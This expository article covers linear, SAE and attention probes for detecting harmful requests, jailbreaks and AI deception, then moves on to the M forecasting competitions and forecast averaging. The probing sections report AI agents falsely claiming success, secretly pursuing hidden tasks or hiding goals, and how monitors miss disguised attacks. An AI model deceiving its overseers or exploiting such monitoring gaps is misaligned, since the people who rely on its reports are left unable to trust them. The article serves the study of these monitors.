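One of the covariate-shift tasks was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature achieved an AUROC of 0.99 on this task in English. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the feature's AUROC fell to 0.64 because it does not respond to the French phrase at all. This suggests that it was closer to a detector for an English phrase than for a concept. Removing less relevant features from the SAE probe raised the probe's AUROC on the French sentences by only 0.024.

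### How the early gains shrank

A few months before the paper, its two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, had posted much more hopeful results from a two-week project on about 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. With the most heavily corrupted labels, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 60% of datasets. The researchers concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but later added a note at the top of the post saying that the full study had reversed this conclusion.

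Some of the reversal comes from asking a different question. The early post counted wins, but it also reported that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when data was scarce. A method like that can win a third of the time and still be no use to someone who can't tell in advance when it will win. The advantage SAE probes had when some labels were wrong is harder to explain. The full study used more datasets, a smaller SAE and a slightly different fitting procedure, and any of these could have removed that advantage.

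Even in the early post, logistic regression was the best baseline most of the time, although some of the others could fit curved boundaries. A straight boundary was usually enough for a single activation and at most a thousand examples.

Another apparent gain came from using more of the text. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset when each feature's score was its highest value across all tokens. Kantamneni and Engels tried this on 60 of their datasets, and SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when the SAE probes used only the last token. However, the baselines still used only the last token.

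To make the comparison fair, the researchers built a baseline that also reads every token, now usually called an attention probe. It learns two lists of numbers. One, v, gives each token's activation x a score, as in a linear probe. The other, q, determines how much each token counts:

probe score = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σ exp(q · xₛ)

The weights aₜ add up to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens whose scores v · x are −1, −1 and 3, and whose values of q · x are 0, 0 and 2. The last token gets 79% of the weight and the others get about 11% each, so the probe's score is 2.1, compared with 0.33 for a plain average of the three scores.

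Adding attention probes to the baselines reduced the SAE win rate from 19.6% to 8.7%. In their retrospective, Kantamneni and Engels say that throughout the project, promising SAE results disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They also say they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes it less likely that they gave up on them too early.

The same thing happened when they used SAEs to look for faults in datasets. One SAE feature separated human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. The researchers found the same fault with logistic regression by looking at which tokens it scored highest. They still think SAEs make such faults easier to find in practice, because public tools already supply descriptions of the features. An SAE might also expose a fault that is only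 the second or third strongest pattern in the data, which a single linear probe could miss.

In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader objected that the study used the same layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few clean features at one layer and spread it over many at another, so the wrong layer would hurt a probe restricted to a few features much more than one that can use the whole activation. The objection has some merit, since the researchers chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there.

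### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, reached a similar result on a task with a direct use in safety. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful user requests. The 4,046 training examples included several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, including different jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

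The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar test data, but was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too little chat, so it trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap.

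In another experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe also did worse than one trained on the original activations. It could use the whole reconstruction rather than only 20 features, so the SAE must have lost information about harmful intent.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built synthetic data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may differ from synthetic ones, but a dictionary that misses most of the true features would often lack the one a probe needs.

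After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but it did not conclude that SAEs are useless. SAE features had helped the researchers notice formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, and they then removed those differences. They point out that removing them may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting.

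### Long inputs

A probe in a commercial product has to work on prompts of very different lengths. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed the probes Google has deployed on Gemini. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble legitimate questions about security. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts, but also tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a short request with code.

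A linear probe usually scores a whole prompt by averaging the scores of its tokens, so a short attack barely changes the score of a long prompt. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack. An attention probe can give the attack tokens more weight, but the total weight is fixed, so the attack's share still shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If each attack token gets 148 times the weight of a code token, the attack has 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but less than 2% in the long one.

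The researchers therefore designed a rolling attention probe. It computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and scores the prompt by the highest average, so harmless code elsewhere can no longer dilute the attack. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same inputs. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks because real attacks are rare.

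| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
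| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The two linear probes in the table learned their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine the tokens. Taking the highest moving average instead of the overall average cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so a linear score for each token was enough to find nearly all of them. But it also caused many false alarms, because a prompt with a million tokens offers many chances for one stretch to score highly by accident. This probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling attention probe flagged 11% of them, so its extra flexibility did reduce false alarms.

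Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as using the new design, but training took 22 times as much compute. On long inputs, changing the training data therefore helped about as much as changing how the probe combined tokens.

The gap on short attacks is weaker evidence for elaborate probes, because the Gemini team's linear probe was probably not a strong one. In a separate experiment, the team ran its probes on some of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, where the training and test texts are of the same kind. The attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.951 for Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression and only 0.81 for the team's own linear probe. The team attributed the low score to training settings tuned for much larger probes, and used the logistic regression as its reference instead. Compared with the team's own linear probe,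 the attention probe's advantage would have looked about five times as large.

The remaining 0.03 advantage is harder to attribute to a single cause, because the attention probe reads every token instead of only the last and also passes each activation through a small neural network before weighting it. The logistic regression does neither. The rolling designs did slightly worse than the plain attention probe on these datasets, so the features that help with very long prompts don't help with short ones.

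Making the probes more complex helped little. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. The best design was not statistically significantly better than the rolling attention probe. Combining a probe with a language model helped more. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases in which the probe was least confident, the pair had a lower error rate than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, though these error rates are very uncertain. None of the classifiers was secure against a determined attacker, and the rolling attention probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

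### Which examples a deception probe learns from

Deception is harder to define than a request for help with hacking, and examples of it are harder to collect. A common approach is to train a probe on pairs of instructions. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then feeds it the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. A logistic regression then learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. It uses only those from the early part of the statement, so that it can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

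Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, varying the wording of the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

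These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs but tried only three layers of Gemma, all in the middle or later part of the model. The choice of layer would probably have accounted for more of the variance if they had tried a wider range. Still, the wording of a pair of one-sentence instructions clearly mattered a lot.

The researchers tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. A probe trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on held-out examples from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721. When the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset from a set of probes that each targeted one type of deception, the average rose to 0.797. The largest improvement was on a dataset in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it otherwise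 gets right. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, and a probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697.

The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers picked each probe using its results on the test data. To check how much of the gain might survive, they chose the best of the 16 probes on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It was also the best there 45% of the time, versus about 6% by chance. They also made synthetic datasets for 16 types of deception, and the probe aimed at a given type beat the standard one for 12 of them. Matching a probe to the expected kind of deception therefore seems to help, though less reliably than the 0.797 figure suggests.

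The same study gives strong evidence that most of the shortfall came from training on one kind of example and testing on another, rather than from the linear classifier. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a linear probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A more flexible classifier could hardly have improved on that. These scores don't show that one direction detects deception in every dataset, since each probe may rely on quirks of the dataset it was trained on.

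Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to reduce this shortfall by making the probe simpler. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as various characters, such as a spin doctor or a whistleblower, and averaged the activations for each character. PCA on these averages gave the directions along which the characters differed most. They then trained a logistic regression on each activation's coordinates along the top three directions.

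The resulting probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on whole activations, but sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. This would be expected if a full linear probe learns both the behaviour and the quirks of its dataset, and the three directions leave out many of the quirks. The evidence is still thin because the models were small, some test sets had only 22 to 40 examples, and the researchers had explored several families of characters before settling on these. SAE probes also restrict what a classifier can use, but they transferred worse, so a restriction only helps if it keeps the information needed to detect the behaviour.

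### High AUROC with few detections

A monitor that checks thousands of honest actions for each dishonest one must raise very few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe under that constraint. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and added pressures such as a broken file or a conflicting order. Some agents reported success when they had failed. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise these false reports and tested it on 37 deceptive and 295 honest runs by Gemini models.

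The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 56.8% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and all of them at 5%. A high AUROC is compatible with missing most deceptive runs at a strict threshold. If three honest runs scored higher than 30 of the deceptive ones, that would reverse only 90 of the 10,915 pairs of a deceptive and an honest run, and lower the AUROC by less than 0.01. But a threshold strict enough to exclude those three honest runs would also miss the 30 deceptive ones.

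The false-alarm rate per run would be higher than these figures, because Zhang and colleagues measured it per turn and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. The detection rates are also imprecise, since there were only 37 positives. Gemini's activations are not public, so the researchers replayed its transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. The probe could therefore detect only what a reader of the transcript might notice, not anything Gemini represented internally but left out of the transcript.

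### More data and more flexible probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, varied both the training data and the classifier on the same task. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. In most of those, something earlier in the conversation contradicts the statement. They trained four kinds of probe on the activations of nine open models, the largest being Kimi K3, Nemotron-3 Ultra and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

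The simplest of the four probes averages the scores of linear probes at several layers. Another replaces each linear probe with an MLP. Both read only one token. The other two, EFC and the axial probe, combine many tokens and layers. EFC summarises how the activations vary together across tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use.

The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". On most of the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes reached 0.98, the MLP 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89.

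The inserted question probably helps explain why the simple probes did so well. The model has to draw on the whole transcript to answer it, so it may already have pooled much of the relevant information at the token the linear probe reads. That doesn't explain why Kimi K3 was different, and the researchers ruled out one possible explanation, the way its transcripts keep earlier reasoning. A gap of 0.05 can also matter more than it seems, since AgentDecept's results show that detection at a strict threshold can vary a lot when the AUROC is high.

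The probes' results on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training data grew from about 3,000 transcripts to the full 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. With the full training set, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly better than the 0.977 of the strongest text monitor, a language model that reads the agent's actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the EFC probe on the large Qwen model caught more of the steps after the secret task began than a Kimi K3 monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The thresholds for both the probes and the monitors were set on the test data, so a real deployment would probably see more false alarms or fewer detections.

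The study also tested a simple baseline that needs no probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No". On agent monitoring, the best probe caught more than this baseline. But on eight models that the team or other researchers had trained to hide a goal, the baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913 and the axial probe 0.908.

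These studies suggest different remedies for different failures. When the evidence sits in a few tokens somewhere in a long input, a linear probe that averages over all the tokens will miss it, and a better way of combining them is worth the added complexity. A more flexible classifier wouldn't fix a deception probe trained on the wrong kind of lie, because it would fit those examples more closely. Natarajan and colleagues raised their linear probes' scores from an average of 0.689 to almost perfect on most datasets by changing only the training examples.

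## What did the M-competitions find about simple and complex forecasts?

Forecasters were already arguing about simple and complex methods when Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, started the M-competitions, a series of public contests to compare them. In the early contests, complex methods struggled to beat simple ones. Complex methods did better once entrants began to train one model on thousands of related series, although most entrants still lost to a simple benchmark.

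### How a competition works

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales. In most M-competitions, the organisers publish the early part of many series and withhold the end. Entrants forecast the withheld values, and the organisers compare the forecasts with the actual values. They also score a few simple methods, called benchmarks, in the same way.

The simplest benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level and updates it with each new value:

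new level = α × (latest value) + (1 − α) × (old level)

If the old level is 100, the latest value is 120 and α is 0.3, the new level is 106, and the method forecasts 106 for every future month. It has one main number to fit, α. The main alternative in the 1970s was ARIMA, also called the Box-Jenkins method, which predicts a series from several of its past values and past forecast errors. An analyst had to choose how many of each to include and then fit a weight for every one.

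### The 1979 study and the first competition

In 1979, Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 time series and reported to the Royal Statistical Society that exponential smoothing was more accurate than ARIMA. Hyndman describes the hostile discussion that followed in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on finding the model that a series follows. Chris Chatfield suspected that the results reflected the skill of the analysts, who he thought were more comfortable with simple procedures. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted Priestley's theory, and advised Chatfield to read some of the psychology literature on bias.

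They also organised a larger test, the 1982 contest now called M1, in which specialists ran their own methods. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) do not count the 1979 study as a competition because the researchers had supplied all the methods themselves. In *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods*, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series. Simple exponential smoothing, applied after removing the seasonal pattern, had the lowest percentage error. The organisers concluded that sophisticated methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones.

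Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, attribute the failure of the complex methods to two mistaken assumptions. The methods' designers assumed that the model that best fit past data would also forecast best, but a model with many parameters can fit random variation that will not recur. They also assumed that past patterns would continue unchanged. A simple method depends less on the exact pattern, so its accuracy falls less when the pattern changes.

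### Theta in M3

M2 was a small contest with a different design. M3, whose results appeared in 2000, returned to the original format, with 3,003 series and 24 methods. Theta won among the published methods. Its inventors had described it in such complicated terms that it did not look simple.

Theta makes two curves from each series. The first is the straight trend line through the data, and the second doubles each data point's distance from that line. Theta extends the first curve as a straight line and the second by exponential smoothing, then averages the two forecasts. Hyndman and a colleague later showed that this amounts to combining a linear trend with simple exponential smoothing. In effect, the forecast follows half the slope of the past trend. If sales have been rising by 4 units a month, Theta predicts a rise of 2 units a month.

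The only neural network in M3 did relatively poorly. In 2006, other researchers held a contest for neural network methods on 111 of the monthly M3 series, and none of the more than 60 algorithms submitted beat the original M3 entrants. Hyndman thinks the series were too short, since the longest had only 126 values. A neural network fitted to one such series may have more weights than data points.

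### Smyl's hybrid in M4

The organisers of M4, held in 2018, released 100,000 time series, and about 50 of the 248 participants completed the task. The main benchmark was an average of three versions of exponential smoothing. The winning method, by Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Its error was close to 10% lower than the benchmark's, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*.

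Smyl's method gave each series its own smoothing level and seasonal factors, and divided the data by both, so that series counted in millions and series counted in dozens were on the same scale. A neural network then predicted how the rescaled values would continue, and the method multiplied its predictions by the level and seasonal factor. For a series with a level of 200 and a December factor of 1.2, a network output of 1.05 gives a forecast of 200 × 1.2 × 1.05 = 252. The method fitted only a few numbers to each series separately, and fitted the network's weights to thousands of series together.

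*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that all six pure machine-learning entries, which lacked this statistical part, were less accurate than the benchmark average. Only one beat Naive2, a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) counts 49 competitors, so the six were a small sample of what machine learning could do.

### How the M4 score works

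M4 ranked entrants by the overall weighted average (OWA), which combines two measures of error. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the true value. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average error by the average error that a naive one-step forecast would have made on the published data. The OWA compares both with Naive2:

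OWA = ½ × (sMAPE ÷ sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE ÷ MASE of Naive2)

Suppose the published values are 10, 14, 12 and 18, with no seasonal pattern, and the withheld values are 20 and 24. The published series moved by 4, 2 and 6, so the naive one-step error averages 4. Naive2 forecasts 18 twice and misses by 2 and 6, which also average 4, so its MASE is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. Its two percentage errors are 2 ÷ 19 and 6 ÷ 21, which average 19.5%.

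| Method | Forecasts | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 18, 18 | 19.5% | 1.00 |
| An entrant | 19, 19 | 14.2% | 0.75 |

The entrant's OWA is ½ × (14.2 ÷ 19.5 + 0.75 ÷ 1.00) = 0.74, so its error is about 26% lower than Naive2's. In the competition, the organisers averaged each measure over all the series before dividing. An OWA below 1 means only that a method beat Naive2, which was easier to beat than the average of three smoothing methods.

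### Learning from many series in M5

Forecasters call a method local if it fits each series separately, and global if it fits one model to many series at once. A global model has far more data to learn from, but it can go wrong if the series behave differently from one another (Staněk, 2024, *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*). Smyl's method was partly global. The series in M5, held in 2020, were much better suited to global models.

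Walmart supplied the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores. Adding these up gave 42,840 series at 12 levels, from one product in one store to the company-wide total. Entrants received more than five years of data, including prices, holidays and other events, and forecast the next 28 days. The organisers' main benchmark fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts.

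*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner's error was 22.4% lower than the benchmark's. The winning margins in M3 and M4 had been under 10%. The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience. Im used gradient-boosted trees, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. One tree might split the data by day of the week, and another by whether the price had just dropped. Im trained 220 models, some on all the products in a store and others on a single category or department. Each forecast was a plain average of six models.

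Training across products helps because a single product's history contains so little information. It covers at most 1,913 days, many of them without a sale, and only six Super Bowls. The products in one store provide up to 5.8 million daily records, from which a model can learn how different kinds of product respond to a Super Bowl or a price cut. All of the top 50 teams trained across series in some way. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) notes that tree-based methods also dominated a parallel contest on estimating uncertainty.

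M5 does not show how much of the gain came from learning across series, because the winner also used information that the benchmark did not use. When the organisers added information on promotions and events to one version of exponential smoothing, its error fell by about 6%, and the same kind of information improved ARIMA by 13%. The organisers think that learning across series and the trees' ability to fit nonlinear patterns probably account for some of the winner's lead, but they did not test the two separately.

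The lead was also very uneven. Based on the published scores, Im's error was about 53% lower than the benchmark's for Walmart's total sales but only about 3% lower for single products in single stores. Both levels had the same weight in the final score, as did every level between them, although the total is one series and the product-store level has 30,490. Small errors in the same direction across thousands of products can add up to a large error in the total, which may be why better models helped most there.

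Most teams did much worse than Im. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat exponential smoothing, and fewer than half beat the naive forecast. Some of the teams that did badly had probably lost interest, since 2,939 teams submitted nothing in the final phase. But even if all 415 successful teams were among the 2,568 that did submit, 84% of those 2,568 did not beat exponential smoothing.

Another 257 teams had submitted forecasts that would have beaten exponential smoothing, but chose other forecasts for the final evaluation. The organisers suspect that these teams relied on misleading validation scores. Kantamneni and colleagues imagine a practitioner whose validation scores are misleading about SAE probes in much the same way.

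### Little to learn in M6

In M6, which ran from March 2022 to early 2023, entrants forecast the returns of 100 stocks and investment funds. Every four weeks, they gave the probability that each asset would finish in the best fifth, the second fifth and so on. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth.

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that 38 of the 163 teams that competed from the start (23.3%) beat this benchmark, all by less than 2.5%. Only three teams beat it in all 12 periods. The 125 teams (76.7%) that failed to beat it include 25 that submitted the benchmark's own probabilities. Of the 138 teams that made their own forecasts, 100 (72%) failed to beat it.

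M6 also gave prizes for investment decisions, and Filip Staněk won the combined ranking. He came fourth on forecasts with a neural network that learned from all the assets but kept a few adjustable numbers for each one. Staněk says his accuracy came entirely from predicting which assets would have large price movements in either direction. The network could not predict which assets would outperform the others. Traders compete to exploit any pattern that predicts outperformance, so there may have been little for a global model to find.

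The table compares the competitions.

| Competition | Series | Entrants | Winner | Results against a simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, 1982 | 1,001 | 24 methods | Exponential smoothing, seasonally adjusted | The winner was itself a simple method |
| M3, 2000 | 3,003 | 24 methods | Theta | Winner less than 10% better |
| M4, 2018 | 100,000 | 49 competitors | Smyl's hybrid | Winner close to 10% better; all six pure machine-learning entries failed |
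| M5, 2020 | 42,840 | 5,507 teams | Gradient-boosted trees | Winner 22.4% better; 92.5% of teams failed |
| M6, 2022–23 | 100 assets | 163 ranked teams | Staněk's network (overall winner, fourth on forecasts) | Best forecasts less than 2.5% better; 76.7% of teams failed |

### What the critics said

Critics have long objected that the choice of error measure determines which method wins. The organisers reported the same problem in M1, where the ranking of methods changed with the measure. When Makridakis and colleagues later ran M1's best method on the M3 and M4 data, it compared well with other single methods on percentage errors but did poorly on MASE. They acknowledge that forecasters still do not agree on the best measure. Before M4, some had asked why the organisers would use only two measures. Foresight's *M4 competition* responds that more measures would add complexity, and that other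 researchers could use the published data to look for a consensus.

The M5 organisers weighted products by their dollar sales, because errors on products with higher sales matter more to a retailer. When they ranked the top 50 teams by how well each did on a typical series, Im, the winner, came 13th and the runner-up 47th. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) found that Im's forecasts beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. Im's method was the best for the organisers' objective, but a retailer with a different objective might have preferred another.

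Chatfield's complaint about unskilled use was stronger in 1979, when two researchers had run every method. M1 answered much of it by bringing in specialists, but later developments support part of it. Researchers have since built better automatic procedures for choosing an ARIMA model, and ARIMA now competes with exponential smoothing and sometimes beats it. The early results therefore understated what ARIMA could do, because people could not yet use it as well. The same may be true of the steering methods that Yang and colleagues ran with fixed settings, though this is an inference from a different field.

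Others doubted that the series were typical. The statistician Paul Newbold argued in 1983 against using a single competition to settle such a complex question. *M1 competition*, from the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center, answers that other researchers replicated the findings with new methods and in new competitions. But the M1 and M3 series were all short and positive, and none was weekly or daily. M4 added weekly, daily and hourly data, yet in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019), practitioners at Google still saw differences between the contest and their own problems. The M5 organisers responded to such concerns by using data from a real retailer, but accepted that the detailed results might not apply outside retail.

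Kolassa doubts that they apply even to most retailers. Walmart keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to predict with exponential smoothing. At a shop with frequent promotions, a method that uses information about them might beat exponential smoothing by more. Kolassa also questions whether better forecasts would save much money. Suppose a shop has no stock of a product and will sell three units. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but if the product comes in packs of eight, the shop orders one pack either way. One European retailer could order only 18% of 929 products as single units.

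Prizes can also reward risk-taking. A contestant loses nothing by finishing 50th instead of 20th, so it makes sense to submit unusual forecasts that have a small chance of reaching the top. Similarly, in the investment part of M6, Staněk adjusted how closely his portfolio resembled his rivals' according to his current rank. This improved his chance of a high place despite the strategy's negative expected return. Winning one contest is therefore weaker evidence of skill than repeated strong results would be. M5's final ranking depended on a single 28-day period, whereas M6 scored entrants over 12 separate periods.

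### Pretrained forecasting models

More recently, developers have taken learning across series further by training single large models on series from many fields, such as Nixtla's TimeGPT, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos. Users can apply these models to a new series without fitting anything. According to *Time-series forecasting*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA, such models rival exponential smoothing and ARIMA, but simple combinations of statistical methods still do better on many tasks with a single series. The page briefly summarizes developments from 2023 to 2025, so it is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

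The old competitions are also a poor test for these models. Anyone can download the M1, M3 and M4 data, including the values the organisers once withheld, so those values may be in a pretrained model's training data. A live contest like M6 avoids this problem because entrants submit their forecasts before the outcomes occur.

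## Why does a plain average of forecasts often beat optimal weights?

The winning forecasts in M5 were plain averages of six models, and a median of four simple methods came sixth in M4. In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to calculate the weights that make a combined forecast as accurate as possible. But when forecasters estimate those weights from past errors, the combination is often less accurate than a plain average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

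A plain average often beats optimal weights mainly because the best weights are usually only slightly better than equal ones, and estimating them from a short record loses more accuracy than they can add. Researchers have also pointed to changes over time, the way people select forecasts before combining them, and weak statistical tests.

### Why combining helps at all

In 1906, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Forecast combinations*. Averages can do this because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel. The exact relationship is:

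squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and two forecasts are 90 and 104. Their squared errors are 100 and 16, which average 58. Their mean is 97, and each forecast is 7 away from it, so the spread is 49. The squared error of the average forecast is 58 − 49 = 9, which is lower than that of either forecast.

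If the forecasts were 110 and 104, their squared errors would still average 58, but the spread would be only 9. The average forecast, 107, would have a squared error of 49, which is better than 58 but worse than the better forecast's 16. The spread is never negative, so averaging can't do worse than the mean squared error of the forecasts, but it can do worse than the best one.

*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for unequal weights that add up to 1. The squared error of the combined forecast equals the weighted average of the individual squared errors, minus the sum over all pairs of forecasts of the squared gap between them multiplied by their two weights. Good weights therefore have to favour both accurate forecasts and forecasts that differ from one another.

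### The optimal weight for two forecasts

Bates and Granger assumed that the forecasts were unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over time. A combination puts weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second, so its error is the same weighted average of the two errors. If the errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ, the variance of the combined error is:

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

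This is a U-shaped curve in w. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero, which gives the optimal weight on the first forecast:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.21, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, so the covariance ρσ₁σ₂ is 0.55. The optimal weight on the first forecast is (1.21 − 0.55) / (1 + 1.21 − 1.10) = 0.66 / 1.11, or about 0.595. The combined error has a variance of 0.818 with this weight and 0.828 with equal weights.

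Both figures are far below 1.105, the average variance of the two forecasts. Plain averaging removes 0.277 of that variance and the optimal weight removes only another 0.010, so plain averaging provides nearly all the benefit of combining the forecasts.

For more than two forecasts, the optimal weights come from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. Each forecast's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse, divided by the sum of all the entries in the inverse. The corrected version of difference-of-means also inverts a covariance matrix, but of activations.

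### What estimating the weight costs

Forecasters don't know the variances or the correlation, so they estimate them from n past errors. If the resulting weight differs from the optimal 0.595 by d, the error variance rises by 1.11 × d², where 1.11 is the variance of the difference between the two errors. The plain average uses a weight of 0.5, which is always off by 0.095 and adds 0.010 to the error variance. With 20 past errors, the estimated weight is typically off by 0.19, which adds about 0.04, four times as much.

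In this example, estimating the weights is expected to add about 0.818/n to the error variance, so the plain average has the lower expected error variance until n passes about 82. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives the general rule that, for m forecasts, estimation adds the lowest possible error variance multiplied by (m − 1)/n.

| Past errors | Typical miss in the weight | Error variance with the estimated weight | Error variance of the plain average |
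|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.838 | 0.828 |
| 82 | 0.09 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.822 | 0.828 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.818 | 0.828 |

Collecting 82 quarterly errors takes more than 20 years, and even knowing the weight exactly would improve on the plain average by only 1.2%. These figures are approximate for small n and assume that the errors' statistical properties stay the same throughout.

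Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this estimation error and supported the explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. The clearest case is when the optimal weights are equal. Estimating them then cannot improve on a plain average, because any departure from equal weights is noise.

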